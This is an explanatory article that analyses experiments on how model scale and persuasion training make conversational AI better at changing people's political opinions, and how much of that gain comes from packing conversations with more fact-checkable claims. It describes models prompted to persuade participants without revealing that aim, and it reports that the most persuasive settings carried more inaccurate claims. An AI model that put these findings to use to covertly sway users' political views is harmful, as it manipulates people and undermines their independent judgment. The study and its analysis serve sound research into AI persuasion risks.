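# How far added claims explain the persuasive gains from larger AI models and from training models to persuade

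## What would it mean for added claims to explain an AI model's persuasive gains?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can shift people's political opinions in a short text conversation. Larger models tend to be more persuasive, and further training can make a model more persuasive without making it larger. The leading explanation for these gains is that more persuasive models often make more checkable claims in a conversation, such as statistics, dates and the findings of studies.

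The main evidence comes from three experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, which *Science* published in December 2025. They measured a model's persuasive effect as a difference in average agreement with a political stance, on a scale from 0 to 100, between people whom the model had tried to persuade and a control group. The unit is the percentage point (pp). They also counted fact-checkable claims, meaning statements that someone could check and find true or false. A false statement counts as much as a true one. In their third experiment, four models argued under an instruction to rely on facts and evidence, with these results:

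| Model | Claims per conversation | Persuasive effect (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 10.9 | 10.4 |
| GPT-4.5 | 22.3 | 15.5 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 27.8 | 15.4 |
| Grok-3 | 35.3 | 11.8 |

The first three rows fit the explanation fairly well: twice as many claims or more, and an effect about half as large again. Grok-3 does not fit. It made the most claims and came third, and under the other instructions in the experiment it again made the most claims and came third. So the number of claims can't be the whole story, and the useful question is how much of a given gain it accounts for. (All four models are old by December 2026; none is the newest of its line.)

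### Scale and training

Developers make a language model in two stages. In the first, pre-training, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across trillions of fragments. Model scale here means the amount of computation used in pre-training, counted in floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic. A bigger network or more text increases it. The smallest model in the 2025 experiments, Qwen1.5-0.5B, took about 7 × 10²¹ operations. Grok-3 took an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶, or roughly 64,000 times as many (own calculation). Because the range is so wide, researchers usually estimate the effect of each tenfold increase in computation. Companies do not publish the figures for the commercial models, so researchers use outside estimates.

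Post-training is any later training that shapes how the model behaves. It turns a system that continues text into one that answers questions and follows instructions. Companies do a lot of it, using different methods that are not public, which makes commercial models hard to compare. When GPT-4.5 is more persuasive than GPT-3.5, the cause could be its size or its post-training.

Hackenburg and colleagues avoided this problem by giving ten open models, from the Qwen1.5 and Llama-3.1 families, the same training on 100,000 ordinary conversations that had nothing to do with persuasion. These "chat-tuned" models differ mainly in scale. The researchers used the commercial systems as the companies had trained them, and these are called "developer post-trained" models. The researchers could add persuasion training to either kind. One form was fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate conversations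 that had changed people's minds. The other used a reward model, a second model that predicts how persuasive each of several candidate replies will be, so that the system can send the best one.

A persuasive gain can come from scale, from a developer's post-training or from persuasion training. Added claims might explain most of the gain from one of these sources and little of the gain from another.

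### The 2025 experiments

All three experiments followed the same plan. Between December 2024 and May 2025, the researchers recruited UK adults through Prolific, a website where people answer surveys for pay. They collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 people, many of whom took part more than once.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of 707 issue stances, using ten in the first round of conversations and 697 in the rest. One stance was that the UK should cut its carbon emissions to zero by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. Participants rated the assigned stance on three scales from 0 to 100: whether they supported the policy, whether it was a bad idea (scored in reverse) and whether it would have good consequences. The researchers used the average of the three ratings as the measure of a participant's opinion. Participants then wrote a few words about their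 reasons, talked with a model and rated the stance again on the same scales.

Conversations lasted 2 to 10 turns. Participants could stop after two turns and still be paid, but the average persuasive conversation lasted 7 turns and 9 minutes. The model was instructed to persuade participants of the stance, or to strengthen their agreement if they already held it, without revealing this aim. Most people in the control group chatted with a model about something harmless, such as dogs or working from home, but in the first experiment some read a short non-political message instead.

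A computer made the important choices at random:

- the model, out of 19 across the three experiments;
- the training, where more than one version of the model existed;
- the prompt, usually one of eight persuasion strategies, among them storytelling, appeals to moral values and the "information prompt", which tells the model to argue with many facts and much evidence;
- personalization, meaning whether the model received details about the participant.

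Not every combination existed. The researchers could fine-tune the open Llama models, for instance, but not Grok-3.

Random assignment makes the groups alike on average before the conversation starts, so a later difference in opinion is an effect of what the computer assigned. Between 1.7% and 3.5% of people dropped out after assignment, depending on the round, with slightly more dropping out in some conditions than in others. The main results held when the researchers filled in the missing answers with those people's starting opinions. But the researchers did not assign the number of claims, which depended on what the model wrote in each conversation. This causes much of the difficulty in working out how far added claims explain the persuasive gains.

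### How the researchers counted claims

The experiments produced more than 91,000 persuasive conversations, too many for people to read, so Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract the claims. It found 466,769 in 668,823 AI messages. They told it to list every fact-checkable claim in a message, with enough context (such as the country, years or source) for someone to check the claim on its own, and to leave out anything obvious or widely known. To take two invented examples, "Norway's prisons have a lower reoffending rate than Britain's" would count, but "we all want safer streets" would not. In a separate step that did not affect the count, a version of GPT-4o with web search rated each claim's accuracy.

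To test GPT-4o's counts, two professional fact-checkers counted the claims in 198 of the messages by hand. The average of their counts correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.87, where 1 would mean that the two sets of counts rose and fell together perfectly. Individually, the checkers correlated with GPT-4o at 0.93 and 0.69, and with each other at 0.78. GPT-4o thus agreed with the checkers about as well as they agreed with each other, which is probably as much as can be expected when people can reasonably differ on what counts as a claim.

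A high correlation in this test means only that GPT-4o and the checkers largely agree on which messages hold more claims, not on how many each message holds. A counter that always found twice as many claims as the checkers would still give a correlation of 1, but it would halve every "effect per claim". All 198 messages also came from one model, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the test can't rule out that the counter handles another model's style differently. The researchers partly addressed this worry by repeating the analysis with participants' own ratings of how much they had learned, which involve no counting, and they reached much the same conclusions.

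In the 2025 paper, "information density" is the number of claims the persuader makes in one conversation. The name is slightly misleading because density suggests a rate, such as claims per hundred words, but this is a plain count. A persuader can raise it by packing more claims into each sentence, writing longer messages, or keeping the conversation going. From here on, "claim density" means this same count.

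Longer conversations do not always contain more claims. In the second round of conversations, all with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, the longest used "deep canvassing", a strategy of drawing out the other person's views before arguing. These averaged about nine AI messages and fewer than one claim. Under the information prompt, the model sent about eight messages and made eight claims.

Message length can matter a great deal, though. A follow-up study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared skilled human persuaders with newer AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In one condition, the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length. Its replies shrank from 294 words to 55, and its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, over nearly the same number of turns. Those averages imply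 roughly 2 claims per hundred words for the unrestricted AI and 3.4 for the restricted AI, though the researchers do not report this calculation. The restricted AI was therefore denser in the everyday sense but far less dense when measured by the number of claims, and it was also less persuasive.

Comparisons between studies can mislead in the same way. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reused the 2025 persuasion prompt with a newer model and found 2.01 claims per AI message, nearly three times the 0.70 found in the 2025 experiments. But its conversations were shorter, at about four AI messages each. It averaged 8.5 claims per conversation (own calculation), only about one and a half times the overall average of 5.6 that Hackenburg and colleagues report.

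### Mediators and the share explained

If training makes a model more persuasive *by* making it state more facts, then claim density is a mediator, a variable through which a cause produces its effect. Similarly, weight is a mediator if an exercise programme lowers blood pressure partly by lowering weight.

A mediator needs two links. Here the training has to add claims, and the added claims have to persuade. If either link is missing, nothing flows through claims, however strong the other one is. When both hold, multiplying them gives the part of the gain that runs through claims, and dividing by the whole gain gives the share explained:

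share explained = (claims added × persuasive effect of one more claim) ÷ total gain

In an invented example, persuasion training raises a model's persuasive effect by 2 percentage points (pp). It also adds 4 claims to the average conversation, and each extra claim adds 0.3 pp to the effect. The added claims then account for 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 pp of the 2 pp gain, or 60%. The other 0.8 pp must come from something else, perhaps because the trained model picks better arguments or answers objections more directly.

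The share depends heavily on the inputs. If each claim were worth 0.2 pp, the share would drop to 40%. If the total gain were only 0.5 pp, the same 1.2 pp would be 240% of it. A share above 100% can mean that the claims increased persuasion while something else about the training reduced it, or that one of the inputs is wrong.

Grok-3 is a real example of this. Under the information prompt, it made about 24 more claims per conversation than the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. At 0.3 pp per claim, which is close to the average slope in the 2025 experiments, those claims should have added about 7.3 pp. Grok-3's actual lead was 1.4 pp, so the formula gives a share of roughly 500% (own calculation). Either Grok-3 was much less persuasive in other respects, or its claims added far less than 0.3 pp each. The claims might have been weaker, or each claim might count for less when more than thirty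 others surround it. In the second case, a single fixed value per claim is unsuitable for conversations with this many claims.

The formula also assumes that the value per claim is a causal effect, not a by-product of something else that rises with the number of claims.

### Tracking, causing and carrying

People who say that claims "explain" persuasion may mean any of three things, which are easily confused. An example is *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body where several of the researchers work. A heading in the summary says that information density "drives" persuasion, but the text beneath it makes the weaker claim that density "predicted" larger gains.

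The weaker question is whether claims *track* persuasion, meaning whether the models and prompts that produce more claims also produce larger effects. Averages like those in the table at the start are enough to answer it. A finding that claim density explains some percentage of the *variation* between conditions also addresses this question. That percentage describes how closely claim density and persuasion are related across many conditions, which is different from the share of one particular gain that added claims explain.

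Whether claims cause persuasion is harder to settle. If they do, removing half the claims from a conversation while leaving everything else unchanged should make it less persuasive. Randomly assigning prompts does not test this by itself, because the information prompt includes instructions to give more facts, explain complicated matters simply, and deal with common misconceptions. Any of these might increase persuasion while the number of claims merely rises at the same time.

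Even clear evidence that added claims explain the gains wouldn't show how those claims persuade people. Hackenburg and colleagues list three possibilities in their 2026 paper and state that they can't distinguish between them with their data. Each claim may persuade people a little more. A longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that moves a particular person. Or people may take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing any of them closely.

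The third question is what share of a given gain added claims account for, and the answers to the other two questions do not settle it. Suppose claims do persuade, and a developer trains a model to be warmer and more patient. Its persuasive effect rises by 2 pp, but it makes the same number of claims as before. Added claims account for none of that gain, even though claims still persuade in general. Calculating the share requires the number of claims the change added, how much each added claim persuades in conversations of that kind, and the total gain, all for the same models. A share calculated for persuasion training on Llama-3.1-8B can't be applied to a comparison between two versions of GPT-4o.

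## How closely does persuasion track the number of claims?

In the 2025 experiments, prompts that led a model to make more claims usually also made it more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight prompts and found that each additional claim was associated with a persuasive effect about 0.30 pp larger. Across every combination of model, training, prompt and personalization, the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect. These two figures are the main evidence that the number of claims mediates persuasion, though the 44% is easy to misread.

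### Eight prompts

The eight randomly assigned prompts shared the same opening instruction to persuade and differed in the strategy that followed.

| Prompt | What it told the model to do | Effect compared with the basic prompt (pp) | Claims per conversation, lowest and highest of four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Argue with new facts, studies and expert opinion | +2.29 | 8.0 to 21.8 |
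| Mixed | Pick freely among the other strategies | +1.37 | 3.4 to 12.4 |
| Debate | Combine many kinds of argument and rebut objections | +1.26 | 3.9 to 12.8 |
| Norms | Show that similar or respected people agree | +0.04 | 3.3 to 12.0 |
| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible | 0 | 1.6 to 4.3 |
| Storytelling | Tell moving personal stories | −0.02 | 2.2 to 6.9 |
| Moral reframing | Appeal to the participant's own values | −0.78 | 1.0 to 2.2 |
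| Deep canvassing | Draw out the participant's views before arguing | −1.53 | 0.9 to 2.5 |

The four rounds used different sets of models. The first round of Experiment 1 used thirteen models, from Qwen1.5-0.5B up to the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and the second used only that version of GPT-4o. Experiment 2 used Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-405B, GPT-3.5, GPT-4.5 and the same GPT-4o. Experiment 3 used two versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. The effects in the table are averages over all four rounds, with more weight given to the more precise estimates.

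The information prompt produced the most claims and was the most persuasive. It moved opinion by 10.60 percentage points, 27% more than the basic prompt's 8.34. Moral reframing and deep canvassing produced the fewest claims and persuaded people less than giving the model no strategy.

The models seem to have followed their instructions. GPT-4o rated 1,000 of the conversations for how strongly they used each strategy, and the conversations under each prompt scored highest for the strategy it called for. No human checked these ratings. But the strategies overlap. The mixed prompt contains all of the information prompt's instructions, the norms prompt calls for statistics on local support, and the storytelling prompt tells the model to include relevant facts. Every prompt therefore produced some claims, but the number varied widely, and the comparison depends on that variation.

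Persuasion doesn't track the number of claims perfectly. In the first round, the debate prompt was slightly more persuasive than the information prompt despite producing about three fewer claims, although the difference in persuasion is small enough to be due to chance. The norms prompt is a more serious exception, because it produced between 1.7 and 7.6 more claims than the basic prompt in every round but was no more persuasive on average.

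### From prompt averages to a slope

Comparing people who heard more claims with people who heard fewer would not by itself show whether the claims changed their minds, because participants partly control how many claims they hear. Someone who asks questions and keeps talking will hear more claims, and may also be easier to persuade. Claims and opinion change would then rise together even if the claims had no effect.

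Participants did not choose their prompt, however. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore worked with averages for each prompt: how many claims the models made under it, and how strongly participants agreed with the stance afterwards. Eight prompts in four rounds give 32 pairs of averages. The researchers fitted this line through them:

average agreement = starting level for the round + slope × average number of claims

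Each round needs its own starting level because the rounds differed in more than their claims. Participants ended at about 64 on the 100-point scale in the first round, which covered ten issues, and at about 72 in experiment 3, which covered 697. Much of that gap presumably comes from the issues, so the line compares prompts only within the same round.

The slope was 0.30 percentage points per claim. Given the data and the assumptions of the analysis, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies between 0.23 and 0.38. The researchers specified this analysis before collecting the data, so they did not choose it for its result.

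Experiment 3 shows how well the line fits. Its starting level there is 68.7. The information prompt produced 21.8 claims, so the line predicts agreement of 68.7 + 0.30 × 21.8, or about 75.2. The actual figure was 74.5, which is fairly close. For the norms prompt, with 12.0 claims, the line predicts 72.3, and for the basic prompt, with 4.3 claims, it predicts 70.0. The actual figures were 70.8 and 71.7. The line thus puts the norms prompt 2.3 pp ahead of the basic prompt, when it was really 0.9 pp behind. (The predictions are own calculations.)

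The kind of claim may matter. The norms prompt is an instruction to point to popular support and endorsements. A statistic about how many people favour a policy and a statistic about what the policy would do each count as one claim, but the first may be a weaker reason to change one's mind.

The researchers' method gives more weight to the more precise averages. An ordinary straight-line fit to the 32 averages, with a starting level for each round, also gives a slope of 0.30, so the result does not depend on the weighting. Fitting each round separately gives these slopes (own calculations from the published averages):

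| Round | Slope (pp per claim) |
|---|---|
| Experiment 1, first round | 0.40 |
| Experiment 1, second round | 0.42 |
| Experiment 2 | 0.38 |
| Experiment 3 | 0.26 |

The overall slope of 0.30 is lower than the slopes for three of the four experiments because experiment 3 has the most influence on it. Claim counts in that experiment ran from about 2 to about 22, a much wider range than in the others, and widely separated points affect a line's slope most. Experiment 3 supplies about 72% of the variation in claims used to fit the line (own calculation). Its lower slope could mean that each claim adds less in a conversation that already has many, or it could reflect the different models in that experiment, and these averages can't distinguish between the two explanations.

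### A precise slope and an imprecise correlation

The same comparison gave a correlation of 0.77 between claims and agreement, with a 95% range of 0.09 to 0.99. (Hackenburg and colleagues' July 2025 preprint of the paper gave 0.76, with a range of 0.05 to 0.99.) The range covers almost every possible positive value, so claim counts could be nearly useless for predicting which prompts persuade best, or nearly sufficient.

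The slope can be precise even when the correlation is not. The slope is how much agreement rises with each claim, while the correlation is how closely the prompts keep to a line, whether that line is steep or shallow. To estimate the correlation, the researchers had to separate real differences between prompts from chance variation in the averages, and the real differences are small. The typical difference in agreement between prompts is about 0.9 pp, but the data are compatible with anything from 0.2 to 1.8 pp. Each average has a chance error of about 0.3 to 0.4 pp. If the real differences are at the low end, chance accounts for much of the visible scatter, and the true correlation is hard to estimate from these data.

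The correlation also in effect compares only eight prompts, each with one typical claim count and one typical level of agreement across the rounds, and eight points are rarely enough to estimate a correlation precisely. The slope uses all 32 averages, which cover a wide range of claim counts.

The range around the slope may still be somewhat too narrow, because its calculation treats the 32 averages as independent. They come from the same eight prompts, and a prompt's peculiarities carry over from one round to the next. In all four rounds, deep canvassing fell 0.4 to 1.2 pp below the line and the mixed prompt was 0.2 to 1.1 pp above it (own calculations). Something about these two prompts other than the number of claims probably affected how persuasive they were.

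When Hackenburg and colleagues replaced the counts with participants' ratings of how much they had learned, the correlation with agreement rose to 0.90, with a range of 0.55 to 1.00. Perhaps a raw count misses part of what makes a conversation informative. But unlike the counts, the ratings may be affected by persuasion itself, because people who have just changed their minds may conclude that they must have learned something.

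### What the 44% measures

The slope comes from comparing prompts. To bring in models, training and personalization as well, the researchers ran a supplementary analysis across all their conditions. A condition is one combination of settings, such as GPT-4.5 in experiment 3 with a reward model, the storytelling prompt and no personal details about the participant. The analysis had four steps:

1. The researchers trained a random forest to predict how many claims a model makes in each condition. A random forest is a program that builds many decision trees and averages their predictions. Each tree sorts cases with questions such as "Is this the information prompt?"
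2. They divided the data into parts and predicted the claims in each part with a forest trained on the others. A talkative participant therefore could not raise the prediction for his or her own conversation.
3. They put the predicted number of claims into a regression, an equation that predicts each participant's agreement after the conversation. The equation also used the participant's agreement beforehand and the experiment he or she took part in.
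4. They compared the R² of this regression, meaning the share of the variation in agreement that it accounts for, with the R² of two others. The baseline leaves out the predicted claims. The upper bound adds predictions from another random forest, trained directly on how much people's opinions changed in each condition. It is meant to capture everything that the settings can predict, whether or not it has to do with claims.

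The share explained by claims then follows from the three values:

share of variability explained = (R² with claims − baseline R²) ÷ (upper-bound R² − baseline R²)

Suppose, using invented values, that the baseline R² is 0.5000. Most of that would come from people's earlier opinions, since people usually end a conversation close to where they began. Adding the predicted claims raises R² to 0.5044, and the upper bound is 0.5100. The settings can then account for at most 0.0100 beyond the baseline. Claims account for 0.0044, which is less than half a percent of all the variation between participants but 44% of the small part that depends on the settings.

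Among developer post-trained models alone, the figure is 75%. The difference may arise partly because the full analysis includes small chat-tuned models like Qwen1.5-0.5B, which had an effect of only 1.2 pp. Such a model may fail to persuade for reasons that have little to do with claims, such as muddled writing.

Grok-3 made the most claims in experiment 3 but was not the most persuasive model. The figure can still be as high as 75% because the regression is run on individual participants, and only about 3.5% of the persuasive conversations with developer post-trained models were with Grok-3 (own calculation).

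Both percentages also depend on the upper bound. If the second random forest misses real differences between conditions, the upper bound is too low and the share credited to claims is too high. Hackenburg and colleagues give no uncertainty range for either percentage.

### What the 44% does not measure

The 44% is a share of the variation between conditions, not of the gain from larger models or persuasion training, though the two are easy to confuse. In their discussion, the researchers name model scale, post-training and prompting, then attribute about half of the explainable variance "caused by these factors" to the number of claims. But the analysis pools all the settings, and prompts strongly affect both the number of claims and persuasion. The number of claims could therefore explain much of the overall variation but none of the effect of training.

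An invented example with four conditions shows how:

| Model | Prompt | Claims | Persuasive effect (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without persuasion training | Basic | 2 | 8 |
| Without persuasion training | Information | 12 | 11 |
| With persuasion training | Basic | 2 | 10 |
| With persuasion training | Information | 12 | 13 |

The number of claims explains 69% of the variation in persuasive effect between these four conditions, because the information prompt adds ten claims and 3 percentage points with or without persuasion training. But persuasion training adds 2 percentage points under either prompt without adding any claims, so added claims explain none of the gain from training.

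This is quite possible in the real data. In the second round of experiment 1, all 25,650 persuasive conversations used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Neither the model nor its training varied, so only the prompt and personalization could make one condition more persuasive than another. That round accounts for 28% of the persuasive conversations in the three experiments and 45% of those with developer post-trained models (own calculation), so nearly half of the data behind the 75% contain no information about scale or training.

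The analysis doesn't show that claims cause the persuasion, either, because the information prompt asks for more than extra facts.

### The most persuasive settings

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how persuasive an AI could be with all its settings chosen for persuasion. They used a random forest to predict the change in opinion in each condition, and picked out the 500 conversations with the highest predictions. They then measured the effect that these conversations had actually had. (They left out the first round of experiment 1, which used a different set of issues.)

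| | The 500 conversations | Average of all persuasive conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive effect | 15.9 pp | 9.4 pp |
| Effect on people who initially disagreed | 26.1 pp | 15.2 pp |
| Claims per conversation | 22.5 | 5.6 |
| Claims rated inaccurate | 30.0% | 16.0% |

The 500 conversations were thus 6.5 pp more persuasive than average and contained 16.9 more claims. At 0.30 pp per claim, the extra claims would add about 5.1 pp, or 78% of the difference. The slope's 95% range gives 3.9 to 6.4 pp, or 60% to 99%. The slope of 0.26 from experiment 3 alone gives 4.4 pp, or about two thirds (all own calculations).

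Choosing all the settings added little to the persuasion already achieved with a good model and the information prompt. In experiment 3, GPT-4.5 reached 15.5 pp with 22.3 claims under that prompt. But its lead over the average conversation doesn't come from claims alone, because GPT-4.5 also differs in scale and post-training from the weaker models included in that average. We can't work out how much of the lead those differences would have produced without any extra claims by multiplying the extra claims by 0.30.

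The calculation also applies the slope to conversations with far more claims than most of those used to estimate it. Of the 32 prompt averages, only the one for the information prompt in experiment 3 is above 13 claims, at 21.8. For that prompt, the line predicted about 0.7 pp more agreement than the researchers found.

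## Do larger models persuade better because they make more claims?

In the 2025 experiments, larger models were more persuasive than smaller ones with the same post-training, but extra claims probably explain less than half of that gain. Hackenburg and colleagues don't report how many claims the models of each size made, but they report enough totals to calculate an upper limit. If each claim adds 0.30 percentage points of persuasion, extra claims account for at most about two fifths of the gain from scale.

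### The gain from scale

The researchers measured the persuasive effect of 17 models without persuasion training, then fitted a straight line relating that effect to the logarithm of each model's pre-training computation. The slope of the line is the gain in persuasive effect from each tenfold increase in computation.

| Models | Gain per tenfold increase (pp) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 |
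| Ten chat-tuned models | 1.83 | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| Seven developer post-trained models | 0.32 | −1.18 to 1.85 |

Hackenburg and colleagues planned the analysis of all 17 models before collecting the data and added the separate analyses of the two groups later.

The chat-tuned models matter most here because the researchers gave them all the same post-training. The first round of experiment 1 included all ten. The number before "B" in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values a model learns during training.

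| Chat-tuned model | Computation (10²¹ operations) | Persuasive effect (pp) | Claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 7.2 | 1.24 | 40% |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 25.9 | 1.68 | 51% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 57.6 | 3.07 | 56% |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 168 | 5.44 | 67% |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 336 | 4.89 | 71% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 720 | 5.24 | 69% |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 768 | 7.35 | 71% |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 1,296 | 6.26 | 74% |
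| Llama-3.1-70B | 6,300 | 7.95 | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 36,450 | 8.70 | 74% |

The largest model used about 5,000 times as much computation as the smallest and was seven times as persuasive. The smallest had little effect, with a 95% range of −0.02 to 2.51 percentage points.

The developer post-trained models can't be used to isolate scale in this way, because differences in post-training can easily hide its effect. Qwen1.5-72B-chat is the same pre-trained network as the chat-tuned Qwen1.5-72B, but its developer, Alibaba, did the post-training. Its effect was 8.68 pp, compared with 6.26 pp for the chat-tuned version. That difference of 2.4 pp is more than the chat-tuned models gained from a tenfold increase in computation. Qwen1.5-72B-chat was also about level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which had an effect of 8.43 pp in the same round and used an estimated 29 times as much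 computation (own calculation). In experiment 2, GPT-3.5 and that version of GPT-4o both had an effect of 8.45 pp, although GPT-4o used about 15 times as much computation.

The computation figures for the commercial models are also rough. For GPT-4o, the researchers use an estimate of 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations in the paper's main table but 1.5 × 10²⁶, about four times as many, in two supplementary tables. They base their figure for GPT-4.5 on industry insiders' remarks that it took about ten times as much computation as GPT-4.

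So scale may still matter once a company has trained a model well, even though these models show no clear trend. The 95% range for their slope reaches 1.85 pp per tenfold increase in scale, about the same as the chat-tuned slope. A direct comparison suggests that the two slopes differ by 1.39 pp per tenfold increase, but the difference could be very small, since its range is 0.11 to 2.72.

Even in the chat-tuned comparison, differences between model families could be mistaken for an effect of scale, because the five smallest models are all Qwen1.5 and the two largest are both Llama-3.1. These differences don't seem to cause the trend, though, since persuasion also rises within each family, by about 2.7 pp per tenfold increase in training computation among the seven Qwen models and 2.1 pp among the three Llama models (own calculations, giving each model equal weight). Computation is also an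 imperfect measure of what a model can do. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen1.5-32B used nearly the same amount, because the smaller Llama model was trained on almost four times as much text, yet Qwen1.5-32B was 2.1 pp more persuasive.

The University of Oxford's press release about the experiments, *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), lists as its first key finding that model size isn't the main driver of persuasion. That fairly describes what to expect from the largest models. From the trend line for all 17 models, Hackenburg and colleagues predict that ten times the computation of current leading models would add 1.59 pp to an effect of about 10.6 pp, and a hundred times would add 3.19 pp. Both gains are smaller than the gap between two versions of GPT-4o of the same size. But the enormous increase in computation from the smallest chat-tuned model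 to the largest added 7.5 pp, more than the difference between any two prompts or the gain from any persuasion training in the experiments.

### A line or a curve

A straight line on a logarithmic scale already means diminishing returns, since each further gain of 1.83 pp requires ten times as much computation as the one before. The researchers also compared the line with a flexible curve to check whether the gain per tenfold increase itself shrinks as models grow.

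They had twelve estimates for the chat-tuned models, ten from experiment 1 and two from experiment 2, which used Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-405B again. They left out one estimate at a time, fitted the line and the curve to the rest, and scored how well each predicted the omitted estimate. The curve scored 2.48 points higher, with a standard error of 1.33. The scores are logarithms of probability, so the omitted estimates were about 12 times as likely under the curve as under the line (own calculation).

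The researchers kept the line because the curve's advantage was less than two standard errors, which is not statistically significant. The line also did slightly better for all models together, by 0.51 points (standard error 2.54), and for the developer post-trained models, by 1.21 points (standard error 0.46). Keeping the line was reasonable, but the decision was close for the chat-tuned models, and twelve estimates are too few to establish whether a line or a curve fits better.

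The individual effects do look somewhat curved. The three smallest models fall below the fitted line, Qwen1.5-32B is 1.6 pp above it, and Llama-3.1-405B is almost exactly on it. Persuasion rose by 2.3 pp per tenfold increase in computation between Qwen1.5-0.5B and Llama-3.1-70B. Between Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.1-405B, the rate was only 1.0 pp (own calculations), though the difference between those two models could be due to chance.

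If the curve is right, persuasiveness rises most while models are small and weak, and the straight line overstates how much another tenfold increase would add for the largest models.

### No claim counts by size

Added claims can explain the gain from scale only if larger models make more claims. In their discussion, Hackenburg and colleagues write that insofar as scale, post-training or prompting increased the number of claims, it also increased persuasion. That wording leaves open whether scale increased the number. They plot the number of claims by prompt and by persuasion training, but not by computation.

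The researchers don't report claim counts for chat-tuned models of different sizes in the paper or the supplement. The supplement has eleven tables of conversation statistics, but these give counts of messages rather than claims. Someone may be able to work out the claim counts from the aggregated data and code, which the researchers have released.

The researchers give individual claim counts only for GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. In experiment 3, under the seven prompts other than the information prompt, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o made 2.9 claims per conversation, GPT-4.5 made 8.3 and Grok-3 made 13.0. These counts rise with the models' estimated computation, but the differences may have little to do with scale. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made 9.4 claims, three times as many as the earlier version, and the researchers assume that both versions had the same pre-training, so post-training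 alone can evidently change the count by that much.

Qwen1.5-0.5B sent an average of 7.76 messages per conversation and Llama-3.1-405B sent 7.75. If the larger model made more claims, it must therefore have made more per message, rather than keeping people talking for longer.

### How many claims would it take?

Llama-3.1-405B was 7.46 pp more persuasive than Qwen1.5-0.5B. At 0.30 pp per claim, extra claims would explain that whole lead only if the larger model made about 25 more per conversation, or more than three more per message (own calculations). Conversations across all the experiments averaged only 5.6 claims.

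The first round contained about 87,000 claims in 22,149 conversations, or 3.9 per conversation, based on the average number of claims and the number of conversations under each prompt. Llama-3.1-405B took part in 4,382 of those conversations. If it had made all of these claims and the other twelve models none, it would have averaged about 20 per conversation (own calculations). So at a constant 0.30 pp per claim, the number of claims can't explain the whole difference between these two models.

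Two models at the extremes might be a misleading pair, so it is worth doing the same sum for all the chat-tuned models:

1. In the first round, the nine models larger than Qwen1.5-0.5B had 12,556 conversations and were on average 5.4 pp more persuasive than it was.
2. At 0.30 pp per claim, that lead would take 18 extra claims per conversation.
3. If those nine models had made all 87,000 claims in the round, they would have averaged 6.9 each.
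4. Added claims can therefore explain at most 6.9 ÷ 18, or 39%, of the lead.

The true share is probably lower, because the other models in the round must have made some of the claims. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o had 6,686 of the conversations. In the second round of experiment 1 it averaged about three claims per conversation, and if it did the same in the first, the ceiling drops to 30%. (All these figures are own calculations.)

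The ceiling would be higher if each claim persuaded more. The first-round prompts alone gave a slope of 0.40 pp per claim, which puts the ceiling at 52%, or about 40% after setting aside GPT-4o's likely share of the claims. The ceiling could be higher still if the first few claims in a conversation persuade more than later ones, since the smallest models may have made very few claims.

A larger model's claims might also be better. The share that the fact-checking model rated accurate rose from 40% for Qwen1.5-0.5B to 74% for Llama-3.1-405B, with a fitted trend of 5.0 percentage points per tenfold increase in computation (95% range 2.3 to 7.8). If people find accurate claims more convincing, or if the models that get their facts right also choose more relevant ones, each claim from a large model could add more than 0.30 percentage points of persuasion. Claims would then matter more than the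 ceiling allows, but because of their quality rather than their number.

One of the researchers' analyses might seem to support the idea that larger models persuade better because they make more claims. It compared the average change in opinion in each condition with the total number of claims and the number of inaccurate ones. In the first round, each additional claim was associated with 1.21 percentage points more persuasion, and each inaccurate claim with 3.45 points less. At 1.21 points per claim, about six extra accurate claims would account for Llama-3.1-405B's whole lead.

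But that analysis compares models as well as prompts. Taken literally, it means one more inaccurate claim reduces persuasion by 2.2 pp, which is hard to believe. In the three later rounds, none of which included the small Qwen models, the reduction was between 0.20 and 0.35 pp. The most likely reason for the large first-round estimates is that small models made many false claims and were also unpersuasive for other reasons. Using the 1.21 pp estimate to explain the gain from scale would be circular, because the estimate partly reflects that gain.

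### Coherence as a rival explanation

A weak model may fail to persuade because it writes badly or wanders off the subject. Three of the same researchers had already found evidence for this in an experiment with single messages. *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) tested 24 models, from Pythia-70M (70 million parameters) to GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. The open models received identical post-training, and each of the 24 wrote 30 messages on ten US political issues, 720 in all. The 25,982 American participants gave their opinions after reading either one message of roughly 150 to 250 words, written by a model or a human, or nothing.

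Persuasion rose by 1.26 pp for each unit of the natural logarithm of a model's parameters, or about 2.9 pp for each tenfold increase in size (own calculation). The researchers found no sign that the trend curved on a logarithmic scale. They describe the returns as sharply diminishing because the same gain takes ever larger increases in size. GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, for example, were not significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B. The researchers dropped "log scaling law" from the title when they published the study in a journal the next year as *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*.

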